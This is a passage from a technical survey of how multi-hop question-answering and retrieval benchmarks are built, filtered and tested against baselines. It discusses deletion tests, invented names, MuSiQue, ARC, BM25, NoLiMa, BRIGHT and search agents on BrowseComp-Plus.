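After deleting documents, a researcher can run the same model with no documents. If it still succeeds, it doesn't need the remaining text. If it fails, the researcher can use a restricted reader to check whether one of the remaining documents is enough, and a matching or counting rule to check for surface cues.

Memory probably explains part of the difference between benchmarks. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini without documents got 29.4% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, 23.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 13.1% of MuSiQue questions. MuSiQue is the hardest to answer from memory and has the highest BNR. But 13.1% is far below the roughly three quarters of correct MuSiQue answers that stayed correct after a deletion, although the models in the audit are newer and can probably answer more questions from memory.

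A no-document run can underestimate the role of memory here, because the model has to recall the whole chain, whereas after a single deletion it only has to recall the missing fact and can read the rest. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a question that asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model must supply that fact itself. A researcher would have to ask about each step separately, without documents, to detect this kind of recall.

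Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. They attribute most of these correct answers to what the models already knew, but also list yes-or-no questions, small sets of options and lucky guesses about what ambiguous questions meant. Some cases were rating errors, in which another language model had wrongly labeled the text insufficient.

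Deletion can also show that a document matters mainly because it helps a model decide what to search for next, rather than because it contains the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) used 1,000 HotpotQA questions to study a search agent, a model that runs several searches before answering. The researchers deleted one document the agent had read, replayed the rest of its search and measured whether the answer got worse, whether the next search found less of the required evidence and whether the agent needed more turns. The combined effect on these three measures had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a standard score of the document's usefulness that ignores later searches.

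### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that each step would be necessary. Their framework, REALHOP, makes two main changes.

It first replaces the names in the question, evidence and answer with invented ones. In one example, a chain links Alan Reed to the manuscript *River Notes*, and the manuscript to the North Museum. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript becomes *Winter Letters* and the museum becomes the Harbor Museum. A language model then writes the new facts as sentences and inserts them into the existing passages, keeping the original text as background. Some facts are split across two sentences. For instance, one may list *Winter Letters* as entry E7 in a catalogue, and the other may state that entry E7 is on display at the Harbor Museum.

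The program then adds complete competing paths that lead to wrong answers. Evan's son wrote *Winter Letters*, but his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. A model now has to work out which relative wrote which manuscript, because it can no longer answer by finding the only museum. For every step, the program must include at least one complete path that goes wrong at exactly that step. It also checks that no competing path accidentally supports the right answer. People inspected 100 of the finished questions and accepted 98.

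The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. The rise was about the same when Tao and colleagues compared only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. Between 90% and 93% of correct answers stayed correct after the control deletion, so unstable answers explain only a small part of the result.

Some of the increase would occur however the model reasons, because an invented answer should appear only in the passage for the last step, and deleting that passage makes the question nearly impossible to answer. With the benchmark's mix of two-, three- and four-step questions, these deletions alone would produce a rate of about 41%. For the rate to reach 94.4%, about 90% of the deletions at earlier steps must also have caused a wrong answer. Those earlier deletions are more informative because they leave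 the right answer in the text.

The same calculation helps separate the effects of the two changes, which Tao and colleagues tested on 73 questions:

| Version | Accuracy with all evidence | BNR | Estimated failures after deleting an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 | – |
| Invented names, no competing paths | 93.0 | 57.9 | 29 |
| Invented names and competing paths | 82.8 | 91.3 | 85 |

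The last column assumes that deleting the final step always causes failure. By this estimate, invented names stopped the models from recalling the answer, but the models could still usually skip an earlier step. The competing paths were the main reason the models needed the earlier steps.

The competing paths also affect what happens after a deletion. If the passage about Evan's son is deleted, only the nephew's path remains complete, and a model that might have guessed the Harbor Museum may choose the West Museum instead. Even with all the evidence, 64–70% of the models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing path. The high rate therefore partly reflects how attractive the wrong path is. It is still good evidence that correct answers depend on the whole chain, but not that the model follows the chain in the intended order.

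Tao and colleagues applied the same method to the 81 FRAMES questions, where the rate rose to about 89%, and to 216 long-document questions they modeled on LongBench v2. On the long-document questions, the three models had rates of 96.5–98.1% but answered only 27–41% correctly with the full text. These answers also seem to have been unstable. When the researchers removed a random fifth of the text, only 20–24% of the initially correct answers stayed correct on average. At least half of the correct answers after this removal were to questions the model had missed with the full text. The deletion rates on the long-document questions are therefore harder to interpret than those on MuSiQue.

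### Whether invented names change the task

Invented names could make a question harder for reasons unrelated to combining documents. In the 73-question test, the new names and rewritten evidence lowered the current models' accuracy by only about two points, but they lowered the average accuracy of six older models from 65.5% to 58.8%.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of names more carefully. It used 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts, with ten versions of each containing invented names, dates and numbers. Nine models scored 1.3 to 5.3 points lower on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. When models got a reasoning question wrong on an invented version, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0–3.2% of the time. Familiar names evidently make a text easier to reason about even when the model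 isn't repeating a memorized answer.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *SynthWorlds*, which has 1,200 multi-hop questions in parallel real and invented versions. Without documents, the models scored an F1 of about 20 on the real version and nearly zero on the invented one. When given ten documents that included the necessary ones, they did as well or better with invented names, perhaps because stored knowledge no longer distracted them. The disagreement with *MemoReason* may come from the materials. The *MemoReason* excerpts cover famous topics and were probably in the models' training data, whereas a language model newly wrote both versions of the *SynthWorlds* documents.

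Mixing real and invented names seems to lower accuracy more than replacing them all. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were invented and then partly recovered. Yun and colleagues' questions keep their real subjects but give them invented facts, and that change alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 59.1% to 50.9%. REALHOP also renames the people and things in the question, which should cause fewer conflicts with what a model knows.

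Renaming may also make the inserted sentences easier to find. The name "Evan Hale" occurs only in them, so a keyword search can skip most of the background. The competing paths are meant to keep the search from then picking the right answer, and running TF-IDF and a single-document reader on the rebuilt questions would test whether they work.

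## Using baselines to filter and rebuild benchmarks

Researchers can also run a baseline while building a benchmark, then drop or rewrite the questions it answers correctly. Welbl and colleagues' filtering of WikiHop by document-answer counts was an early example. Filtering can make a benchmark a better test of reasoning, but if researchers remove every question a baseline gets right, its low score on the rest is a result of the filtering and provides no new information.

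### The ARC Challenge Set

The clearest case is ARC, introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018). It contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for grades 3 to 9. The questions come without documents, so a system must search a text collection or rely on knowledge already built into it.

Clark and colleagues ran two simple solvers on every question. The retrieval solver works much like the TF-IDF baseline on WikiHop, but it looks for the best-matching sentence in a web collection of 50 billion tokens. The word-association solver uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two words or phrases occur near each other more often than chance would predict:

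PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur in the same ten-word window, and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if x and y were unrelated. Unrelated phrases get a PMI of zero. For each option, the solver averages the PMI over all pairs of a phrase from the question and a phrase from the option. It then picks the option with the highest average.

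Both solvers correctly answer that a barometer measures air pressure, because many web sentences state this and the words "barometer" and "pressure" often occur together. They fail when asked which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" is more strongly associated with wrong options such as "hardness", and no sentence in the collection states the answer in similar words.

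The 2,590 questions that both solvers missed became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. The table gives percentage scores on the test questions.

| System | Challenge | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver used as a filter | 1.0 | 74.5 |
| PMI solver used as a filter | 2.0 | 77.8 |
| Retrieval solver with a different text collection | 20.3 | 62.6 |
| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 |
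| BiDAF | 26.5 | 50.1 |
| DGEM, the best system on the Challenge Set | 27.1 | 59.0 |

The filtering solvers' scores on the Challenge set follow from how the set was built, and are above zero only because a solver earns partial credit for a tie that includes the right answer. On the two sets combined, these solvers scored about 50% and 53%.

The selection also lowered the scores of related systems. With a new collection of 14 million science sentences, the retrieval solver scored about 49% on the two sets combined, nearly the same as before, but did worse than chance on the Challenge Set. Clark and colleagues suggest that it picks some of the same wrong options with both collections. Most of the other systems they tested also start with a keyword search, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why none did significantly better than chance.

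Some of the difficulty of ARC's Challenge questions lies in finding the right text. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) found that the ARC corpus often contains enough text to answer a Challenge question. A neural reader scored 42 points higher when people selected the relevant sentences for it.

Luck also affected which questions the filter removed. If both solvers picked independently and at random from four options, at least one would be right 44% of the time, which would put the question in the Easy Set. Some demanding questions probably ended up there this way.

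*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) still classes the Challenge Set as a "reasoning-intensive" benchmark. Many of its questions may fit that description, but two simple solvers' failure to answer them isn't enough to show this. It is even weaker evidence that the questions require several documents.

### Making each step depend on the last

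The filter in *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) tests the individual steps of a question. The team took single-step questions from five existing datasets and joined two questions when the answer to one was a name mentioned in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

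Joining two questions doesn't guarantee that a reader needs to answer both. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The reader is supposed to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut and then find his novel. But the question is so specific that the reader can skip the first step, because the paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. In a contrasting example, the last step asks only which novel an author is best known for, and the paragraphs offer three possible answers, so the reader has to know which author the question means.

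Trivedi and colleagues use a simple model to show why a reader can do better by skipping steps. If a reader gets each step right with probability p, it completes k steps with probability pᵏ. When p is 0.9, it completes four steps about 66% of the time. If it can answer the last step without the others 70% of the time, it does better by skipping them.

To prevent this, they set two conditions. Let M be a strong trained reader, C the paragraphs, and q₂ a step that depends on a₁, the answer to the step before it:

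M(q₂ with a₁ hidden, C) ≠ a₂

M(qᵢ, no paragraphs) ≠ aᵢ, for every step i

The reader model should fail on the later step without the earlier answer, and on every step without any text. The team used Longformer models as the reader and allowed some partially correct answers. The filter kept 74.5% of the candidate first steps but only 26.5% of the later steps. But the team checked only the first steps without text, so a model may still answer later ones from memory.

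They built chains of two to four steps from the surviving pairs, and crowd workers turned the chains into 24,814 questions. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors contain the answers to other single-step questions, so the real evidence doesn't stand out as a different kind of text. They also kept all single-step questions, answers and supporting paragraphs from the training set out of the development and test sets.

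The table gives answer F1 scores on the development questions, with the models trained on about 20,000 examples from each benchmark.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader limited to one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Reader without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Reader without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

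The single-paragraph reader scored about 33 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, while people scored only 6.5 points lower. Faulty questions therefore can't explain most of the reader's drop.

The filter made the questions harder and also increased the advantage of seeing every paragraph. On a version of the dataset built without it, the single-paragraph reader scored 59.2 and a reader that saw every paragraph scored 60.6. With the filter, they scored 32.0 and 42.3, so the gap grew from about one point to ten. Separating the training and test material also lowered the single-paragraph reader's score, which was 85.1 with an ordinary random split. A reader that never saw the question scored 69.5 with that split.

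MuSiQue still allows disconnected reasoning. The model used for the DiRe test scored 47.3 on MuSiQue under normal conditions and could have earned about 80% of that score without connecting the facts. The share was almost the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Because MuSiQue uses real names, newer models can also recall missing facts, and REALHOP addresses this problem by using invented names.

A stricter version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one step. A model earns credit only if it correctly identifies which copy is answerable. On the test questions, the single-paragraph reader's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best full reader's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The scoring itself causes some of this difference, because a system that reads only one paragraph can't tell whether evidence is missing from the others.

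### Adding misleading documents

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, kept HotpotQA's questions and changed the documents. They inspected 50 bridge questions and found that a reader could skip the first step in 26 of them.

One question concerns the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. His article names Tata Consultancy Services, and the company's article gives its headquarters as Mumbai. None of the distractors mentions a headquarters, so a reader can find the answer by looking for that word.

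Jiang and Bansal's program copies the company article, then changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi" in the copy and replaces the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, "Valencia Street Circuit". Two articles now mention a headquarters, so the reader needs Warrier's article to choose between them. The original answer remains correct because nothing connects Warrier with the invented company.

Adding fake documents like this one lowered a neural reader's exact-match accuracy from 42.3% to 26.7%. After training on examples that included fake documents, the reader reached 37.7%. It may have learned to follow the link between articles or to recognize the fakes.

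Jiang and Bansal guarded against one such clue. A fake document's title would normally appear nowhere else in the supplied text, so they added another document that contained the same title. Other clues can remain. The fake article in their example places Delhi in Maharashtra, Mumbai's state, and a current language model might reject it for that error alone.

### Recent filters and human audits

More recent benchmarks use language models to write questions and then filter them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HMARS*, had GPT-5.1 write 10 to 15 questions about each of 29 long documents, split into 1,024-token chunks. They kept a question only if it had at least four supporting chunks and a search found no more than half of them. The search could return as many chunks as the question had supporting ones. This left 195 questions, roughly 45–67% of those written, with an average of 8.6 supporting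 chunks each.

The filter shows that one search method misses much of the marked evidence, but not that a model needs all of it. Combining Li and colleagues' results across question types gives these figures:

| Method | Supporting chunks found | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search returning 10 chunks | 33% | 63% |
| Search returning 20 chunks | 57% | 76% |
| HMARS, their own system | 99% | 79% |

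Finding nearly all the evidence instead of 57% of it raised accuracy by only about three points. Many questions evidently don't need every marked chunk, although the language model that graded the answers may also have accepted incomplete ones. The comparison between search and HMARS has the same problem as the ARC scores. Li and colleagues filtered the questions with the same search model they later used as a baseline, which guaranteed that the baseline would find little of the evidence.

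*DocSkill* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) relied on judgments of whether a question needs several pages. The benchmark has 60,000 questions in ten languages about documents averaging 68 pages. GPT-5.6 wrote the questions and, in a separate run, scored them on several criteria, including whether they needed more than one page. Two human annotators then judged each question in a sample of 1,200, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 95.3% as valid, correctly answered, supported by the evidence and dependent on several pages.

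An audit can show what a failed search cannot, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. But people may judge that several pages are necessary even when a system can guess the answer from one, as happened with HotpotQA. A score for a model restricted to single pages would help show whether Huang and colleagues' benchmark has the same problem, but they don't report one.

The two methods complement each other because a baseline filter checks whether a particular system can answer with less evidence, while an audit checks whether a careful reader should need that evidence. MuSiQue's filter provides more direct evidence of dependence between steps than either of these newer checks, because it hides the exact fact that links the steps. The newer benchmarks also place all the evidence for a question in one document, so they don't directly test reasoning across documents.

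*BMGQ* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites easy questions instead of dropping them. If most of the language models it tries answer a question correctly, the program makes the clues vaguer and tests the question again. For example, "Japan Airlines" might become "a major East Asian carrier". GPT-5 correctly answered 37% of the resulting questions, compared with 76% on HotpotQA.

The rewriting can make questions very unnatural. One asks for a camera manufacturer and gives four clues: a product it showed at a trade event, the state agency that acquired it, the assassination of the agency's head, and the merger that created the ruling party of the company's former country. Even if the question is difficult, a model that recognizes the company from one clue doesn't need to combine the clues.

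### The costs of filtering

Filtering leaves fewer questions, which makes scores less precise. With 195 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about three points, as large as the difference between HMARS and the 20-chunk search.

Keeping only the questions that one model gets wrong can also distort comparisons. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If researchers keep only the 200 questions that the first model misses, it scores zero and the second scores about 80%, although the two are equally good. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that such filtering rewards researchers for building models that make different errors instead of fewer. They also argue that it can leave a benchmark with no questions testing skills that the filtering model already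 has.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects with AFLite, a filter that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced. AFLite uses a language model to turn each example into a list of numbers, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the dataset, and removes examples that the classifiers usually get right. They tried 18 language models in the filter, on four benchmarks. On MNLI, where chance is about 33%, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

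The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and a model usually fell several places when the filter was based on it. Stronger filters also selected more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these examples may be difficult but valid, while others may be ambiguous or mislabeled.

One argument for filtering is that researchers don't know every shortcut in advance. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues that AFLite, unlike methods designed around known clues, can remove examples with previously unknown biases. Phang and colleagues also consider filtering a viable way to make harder benchmarks. They note that rankings naturally become less stable when most models score close to chance. They suggest filtering with several different models and recommend against using the filtering model to measure how difficult the filtered benchmark is.

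Trivedi and colleagues had filtered MuSiQue using transformers, so they checked whether it was hard only for that type of neural network. An older type of network scored just 13.6, so it had no special advantage, though it was also the weakest full reader on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They had earlier removed single-step questions that none of five trained models could even partly answer, to reduce the number of faulty questions. This probably also removed some valid but difficult questions.

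The objection that filtering can remove skills from a benchmark is strongest when the filter is a full reader. Such a model may answer a question by combining documents, and dropping that question removes a test of the skill the benchmark should measure. Filtering with a restricted reader avoids most of this harm.

Even a well-chosen filter can miss shortcuts that appear only in the finished dataset. Trivedi and colleagues retrained their filter on the final MuSiQue training questions and found that it would have rejected 21% of the later steps in the development set. A baseline that researchers don't use for filtering can be a more independent check, because its score on the finished questions isn't fixed in advance.

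## Keyword search as a baseline for long-context and web-research benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks give a model hundreds of thousands of words at once, and others let it search a large collection itself. Researchers run keyword search on both kinds, usually with BM25 instead of plain TF-IDF. The results are easy to misread because most of them measure whether a search finds the evidence, not whether a question needs more than one document.

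### BM25

Like TF-IDF, BM25 gives rare shared words more weight, but it also limits the effect of repeated words and long documents. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, give a general formula. If no word is repeated in the query Q, the score of a document D is

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × (k₁ + 1) × tf / (tf + k₁ × L), summed over the query words q

where tf is the number of times q occurs in D, and

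IDF(q) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

L = 1 − b + b × (length of D / average document length)

IDF is the rarity weight for a word that occurs in n of the N documents. It becomes negative if the word is in more than half of them, and some programs adjust the formula to prevent this.

The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a word stop adding to a document's score. With k₁ at 0.9, a common default, one occurrence in a document of average length multiplies the word's weight by 1, two occurrences by 1.31 and ten by 1.74. The multiplier never exceeds 1.9, whereas in TF-IDF ten occurrences count ten times as much as one.

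The constant b sets how much document length matters, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). When b is 0.4, a document twice the average length has an L of 1.4, and a single occurrence of a word in that document multiplies the word's weight by only 0.84.

Like the TF-IDF baseline on WikiHop, BM25 scores each document separately and so can't combine facts from different ones.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid pairs of facts among unrelated one-sentence lines. In one example, one line says that Himalaya Inc. launched a new smart wearable called FitBand, and another says that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The question is "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?" Suppose there are 1,000 lines with an average of nine words, and that the question's words occur in the numbers of lines shown below. The calculation uses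 natural logarithms and ignores common words.

| Word | Lines containing it | IDF | FitBand line | Mumbai line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wearable | 1 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 0 |
| smart | 20 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0 |
| launched | 50 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0 |
| Mumbai | 1 | 6.50 | 0 | 6.94 |
| based | 30 | 3.46 | 0 | 3.69 |
| **Score** | | | **13.3** | **10.6** |

The Mumbai line scores slightly more than the IDF for each matching word because it has only six words. BM25 ranks the FitBand line first, and a reader who saw only that line would probably answer "FitBand".

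Banerjee and colleagues designed the question to require both lines. But they chose distractors that nobody could confuse with the inserted facts, so the text may contain no other wearable for a model to rule out. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. If many of the questions have the same weakness, these scores are little evidence that the models combined the facts.

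### Finding the evidence and answering the question

People often confuse whether a search finds the evidence with whether one retrieved passage is enough to answer the question. To measure the first, a researcher runs the search and counts the questions for which all the marked evidence is among the top results. To measure the second, the researcher gives a reader the question and a single retrieved passage and scores its answer. A filter like the one used for HMARS, which keeps questions whose evidence a search misses, relies only on the first measurement.

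Each question in MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark about news articles, has two to four marked facts from different articles. Banerjee and colleagues searched for these facts with embedding search, in which a neural network turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank them by similarity of meaning. The top ten results included at least one of the marked facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

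On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 58% correctly from just the top four results, even though these contained all the marked facts for only 14% of the questions. It therefore answered at least 44% of the questions correctly without seeing all the evidence they supposedly require. It may have remembered some facts, found others in unmarked text, or guessed. Of the 50 questions, 37 were comparisons or questions about timing, which often have only two or three plausible answers.

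A search can also find the right document without making the question answerable. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) studied a system that splits MuSiQue questions into steps and retrieves three passages with BM25 at each step. For 30.7% of the steps, the system didn't retrieve the passage marked for that step. For another 27.3%, it retrieved the marked passage, but a language model judged that the retrieved text didn't answer that step's question.

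The second figure may be too high. The judge disagreed with human annotators on 16 of 200 sampled steps, and in 12 of those it rejected a step that they considered answerable. Even so, retrieving more of the marked passages wouldn't necessarily fix every failure. When Mo and colleagues replaced BM25 with embedding search, the share of correct answers barely changed (51.2%, compared with 51.9%).

The share of answerable steps fell from 68.5% at the first step to 18.5% at the fourth. Later searches depend on names the system has to find in earlier steps, so one mistake can make the later steps fail.

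### NoLiMa

A common way to test models on long inputs is to hide one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and ask about it. Many such questions repeat words from the needle, so a model can find it by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this overlap.

*Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The two share no useful keywords, so a keyword search doesn't connect them. A reader must know that the opera house is in Dresden.

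A BM25 failure on NoLiMa can't be evidence that a question requires cross-document reasoning, because the text contains only one relevant sentence and the other fact comes from general knowledge. NoLiMa therefore shows that a lexical baseline can fail on a question that needs only a single passage.

In the original 2025 results, ten of the 12 models scored at most about half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts, according to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*. GPT-4o did best, but it kept most of its short-text accuracy only up to about 8,000 tokens.

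Banerjee and colleagues tested newer models on an adapted version with texts of up to a million characters, or very roughly 240,000 tokens. In one example, the needle is a statement that Stuart is vegan. A one-hop question asks who can't eat fish-based meals. A two-hop question asks who can't eat brandade, and answering it also requires knowing that brandade contains fish. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16 when the models were asked only for an answer.

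| | 100,000 characters, one-hop | 100,000 characters, two-hop | 1 million characters, one-hop | 1 million characters, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 14 | – | – |

GPT-5 made almost no errors, even at the longest length. The adapted version seems easier than the original, because GPT-4o got 30 of 32 questions right at about 24,000 tokens, three times the length at which its accuracy had dropped noticeably in 2025. The adapted version uses only needles about diet. With 16 questions per cell, differences of one or two correct answers mean little.

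Small models still do badly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The same two models scored above 75% at 32,000 tokens on another long-context question-answering task, so length alone doesn't explain their low NoLiMa scores.

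### How deep a search must go

Banerjee and colleagues also measured how many results a search must return to include all the evidence. For the two-hop questions in this analysis, they added a second needle that states the missing fact, such as that brandade is a fish dish. They compared BM25, embedding search and a reranker, which is a language model that reorders the embedding search results by their relevance to the question. The text had a million characters, divided into 5,671 chunks.

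| | Results needed, one-hop | Results needed, two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 307 | 1,061 |
| Embedding search | 104 | 920 |
| Reranker | 1 | 149 |

Each figure is a worst case, because it is the smallest number of results that includes all the evidence for every question tested. For two-hop questions, BM25 had to return more than a quarter of the text.

The reranker ranked the one-hop needle first at every length tested. It scores each passage separately, much like a restricted reader, so finding the needle required recognizing a connection in meaning but not combining passages.

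Banerjee and colleagues attribute the greater depth for two-hop questions to the need to find several pieces of evidence, but the wording probably matters too. The second needle contains the word "brandade", so even BM25 should find it easily. The sentence saying Stuart is vegan is harder to find because the question no longer mentions fish. A system that read the brandade sentence first and then searched for people who don't eat fish would probably need far fewer results.

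The two-hop depths also don't show that a reader needs both sentences, because a model that learned what brandade is during training can answer from the sentence about Stuart alone.

### BRIGHT and rewritten queries

BRIGHT is a benchmark of 1,384 search queries in fields such as biology, economics, programming and mathematics. It tests only retrieval, not question answering. A document counts as relevant if it helps solve the problem in the query, even if the two share few words. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about whether boiled seawater is drinkable. The useful document explains what happens to dissolved salt when water boils.

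The usual metric is nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when a search puts relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results. If each document is either relevant or not, a relevant document at position i earns 1 / log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.39 for fifth. The score is the sum of these values divided by the sum for a perfect ordering. A search that puts the only two relevant documents second and fifth scores (0.63 + 0.39) / (1 + 0.63), or about 0.62, usually written as 62.

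BM25 averages 14.8 on BRIGHT. In *GEM*, Shen and Macdonald (2026) introduced an embedding model that writes reasoning about the query before searching, and it averaged 29.1. They also report scores for BM25 when it searches with reasoning written by GPT-4.

| | BM25 | BM25 with GPT-4's reasoning | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 datasets | 14.8 | 26.5 | 29.1 |
| Biology | 19.2 | 53.6 | 34.7 |
| Psychology | 12.5 | 38.6 | 33.7 |
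| LeetCode programming problems | 24.4 | 19.3 | 35.5 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 6.0 | 3.9 | 16.6 |

BM25 can use only the words in the reasoning. For the seawater question, a language model might write that salt stays behind when water evaporates, and BM25 could match "salt" and "evaporates" to the useful document. The large gains in biology and psychology therefore suggest that BM25's main problem there was vocabulary. The score of 26.5 isn't a lexical baseline because GPT-4 did the reasoning.

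The extra words lowered BM25's scores on LeetCode and Olympiad problems. In programming and mathematics, a relevant document may share a method with the query but have a different subject, so words about the subject can match irrelevant documents.

Shen and Macdonald point out that embedding models given written reasoning may also benefit just from extra overlap. Their model scored 21.0 without writing reasoning first, so much of its lead over plain BM25 depends on that step.

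The BM25 baseline's score depends on which version of BM25 is used. BRIGHT used an unusual version that applies BM25's weighting to the query as well as the documents. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues got 14.8 with this version and 13.7 with ordinary BM25. They also list a score of 36.9 for Reason-Embed-4B, a stronger embedding model. None of these scores measures how many documents a person would need to solve the problem.

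### Agents that search for themselves

BrowseComp's questions were designed to require long searches of the live web, where results can change. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can compare search methods on the same material. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 as the search tool and 70.1% with embedding search. Search-R1, an open-source search agent, answered 3.86% correctly with BM25.

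The two agents using BM25 scored 52 points apart, so neither score can be attributed to BM25 alone. Suppose an agent has to say which country the Pherozeshah Mehta Gardens are in. It searches for the gardens and reads that they are in Mumbai, then searches for Mumbai and reads that the city is in India. Each search only matches words, but the agent reasons across documents when it takes a name from one and uses it to find and interpret another. An agent with a keyword search tool therefore can't serve as a lexical baseline.

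An agent can do well with even simpler tools. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents search the files directly with command-line programs such as grep, which prints the lines that contain a given text. Unlike BM25, grep doesn't rank its results or give rare words more weight. The table shows how GPT-5.4 nano did on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| Search method | Questions answered correctly (%) | Marked documents found, average (%) |
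|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32 | 42.8 |
| Embedding search | 45 | 56.7 |
| Only grep and a tool for reading files | 61 | – |
| Full command line | 73 | 28.0 |

The agent with the full command line answered the most questions correctly but found the smallest share of the marked documents. It found none of them for 30 of the 100 questions, so it got at least three of its 73 correct answers without them. The facts for those answers may have come from unmarked documents or from the model's training data. MiniMax M2.5 must have relied on its training data when it answered many BrowseComp questions without any tools.

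Li and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 830 questions. It got 69.0% right with embedding search and 80.0% with direct search. On 176 questions, only the direct-search agent was right. The embedding-search agent had found all the marked documents for 59 of these questions and some of the marked documents for another 83. Better use of documents, including finer searches within them, therefore explains at least part of the improvement.

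When Li and colleagues added irrelevant documents to double the collection from 100,000 to 200,000, the Sonnet agent's accuracy on 100 questions fell by 13.6 points, and with 400,000 documents it was 37.5%. The questions and their evidence stayed the same, so accuracy fell because searching got harder, not because the questions required combining more documents.

### A fair control

To test whether a web-research benchmark requires cross-document reasoning, a researcher has to limit what the agent can do between searches. In the simplest control, a program searches once, using the question exactly as written, and gives the model only the top passage. The model can't search again or rewrite the query, because either would let it bring in a fact from memory or from another document.

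If the model fails, the passage may not have been enough, or the search may have found the wrong one. A few more runs with the same model can distinguish between these causes.

| What the model receives with the question | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Memory or a guess was enough |
| The top passage from one search | A simple search and one passage were enough |
| Each marked document and distractor, one at a time | One document was enough once someone had found it |
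| All the same documents together | The model could answer without having to search |
| The full collection and search tools | The model could both search and answer |

The third run is a restricted-reader test, so the program should keep only the model's most confident answer. Some of the distractors should be passages that a search ranks highly, because they make a better test than random text. On NoLiMa, *UNREAL* (2026) found that distractors chosen by a search lowered scores more than random ones, even though the necessary passage was always present.

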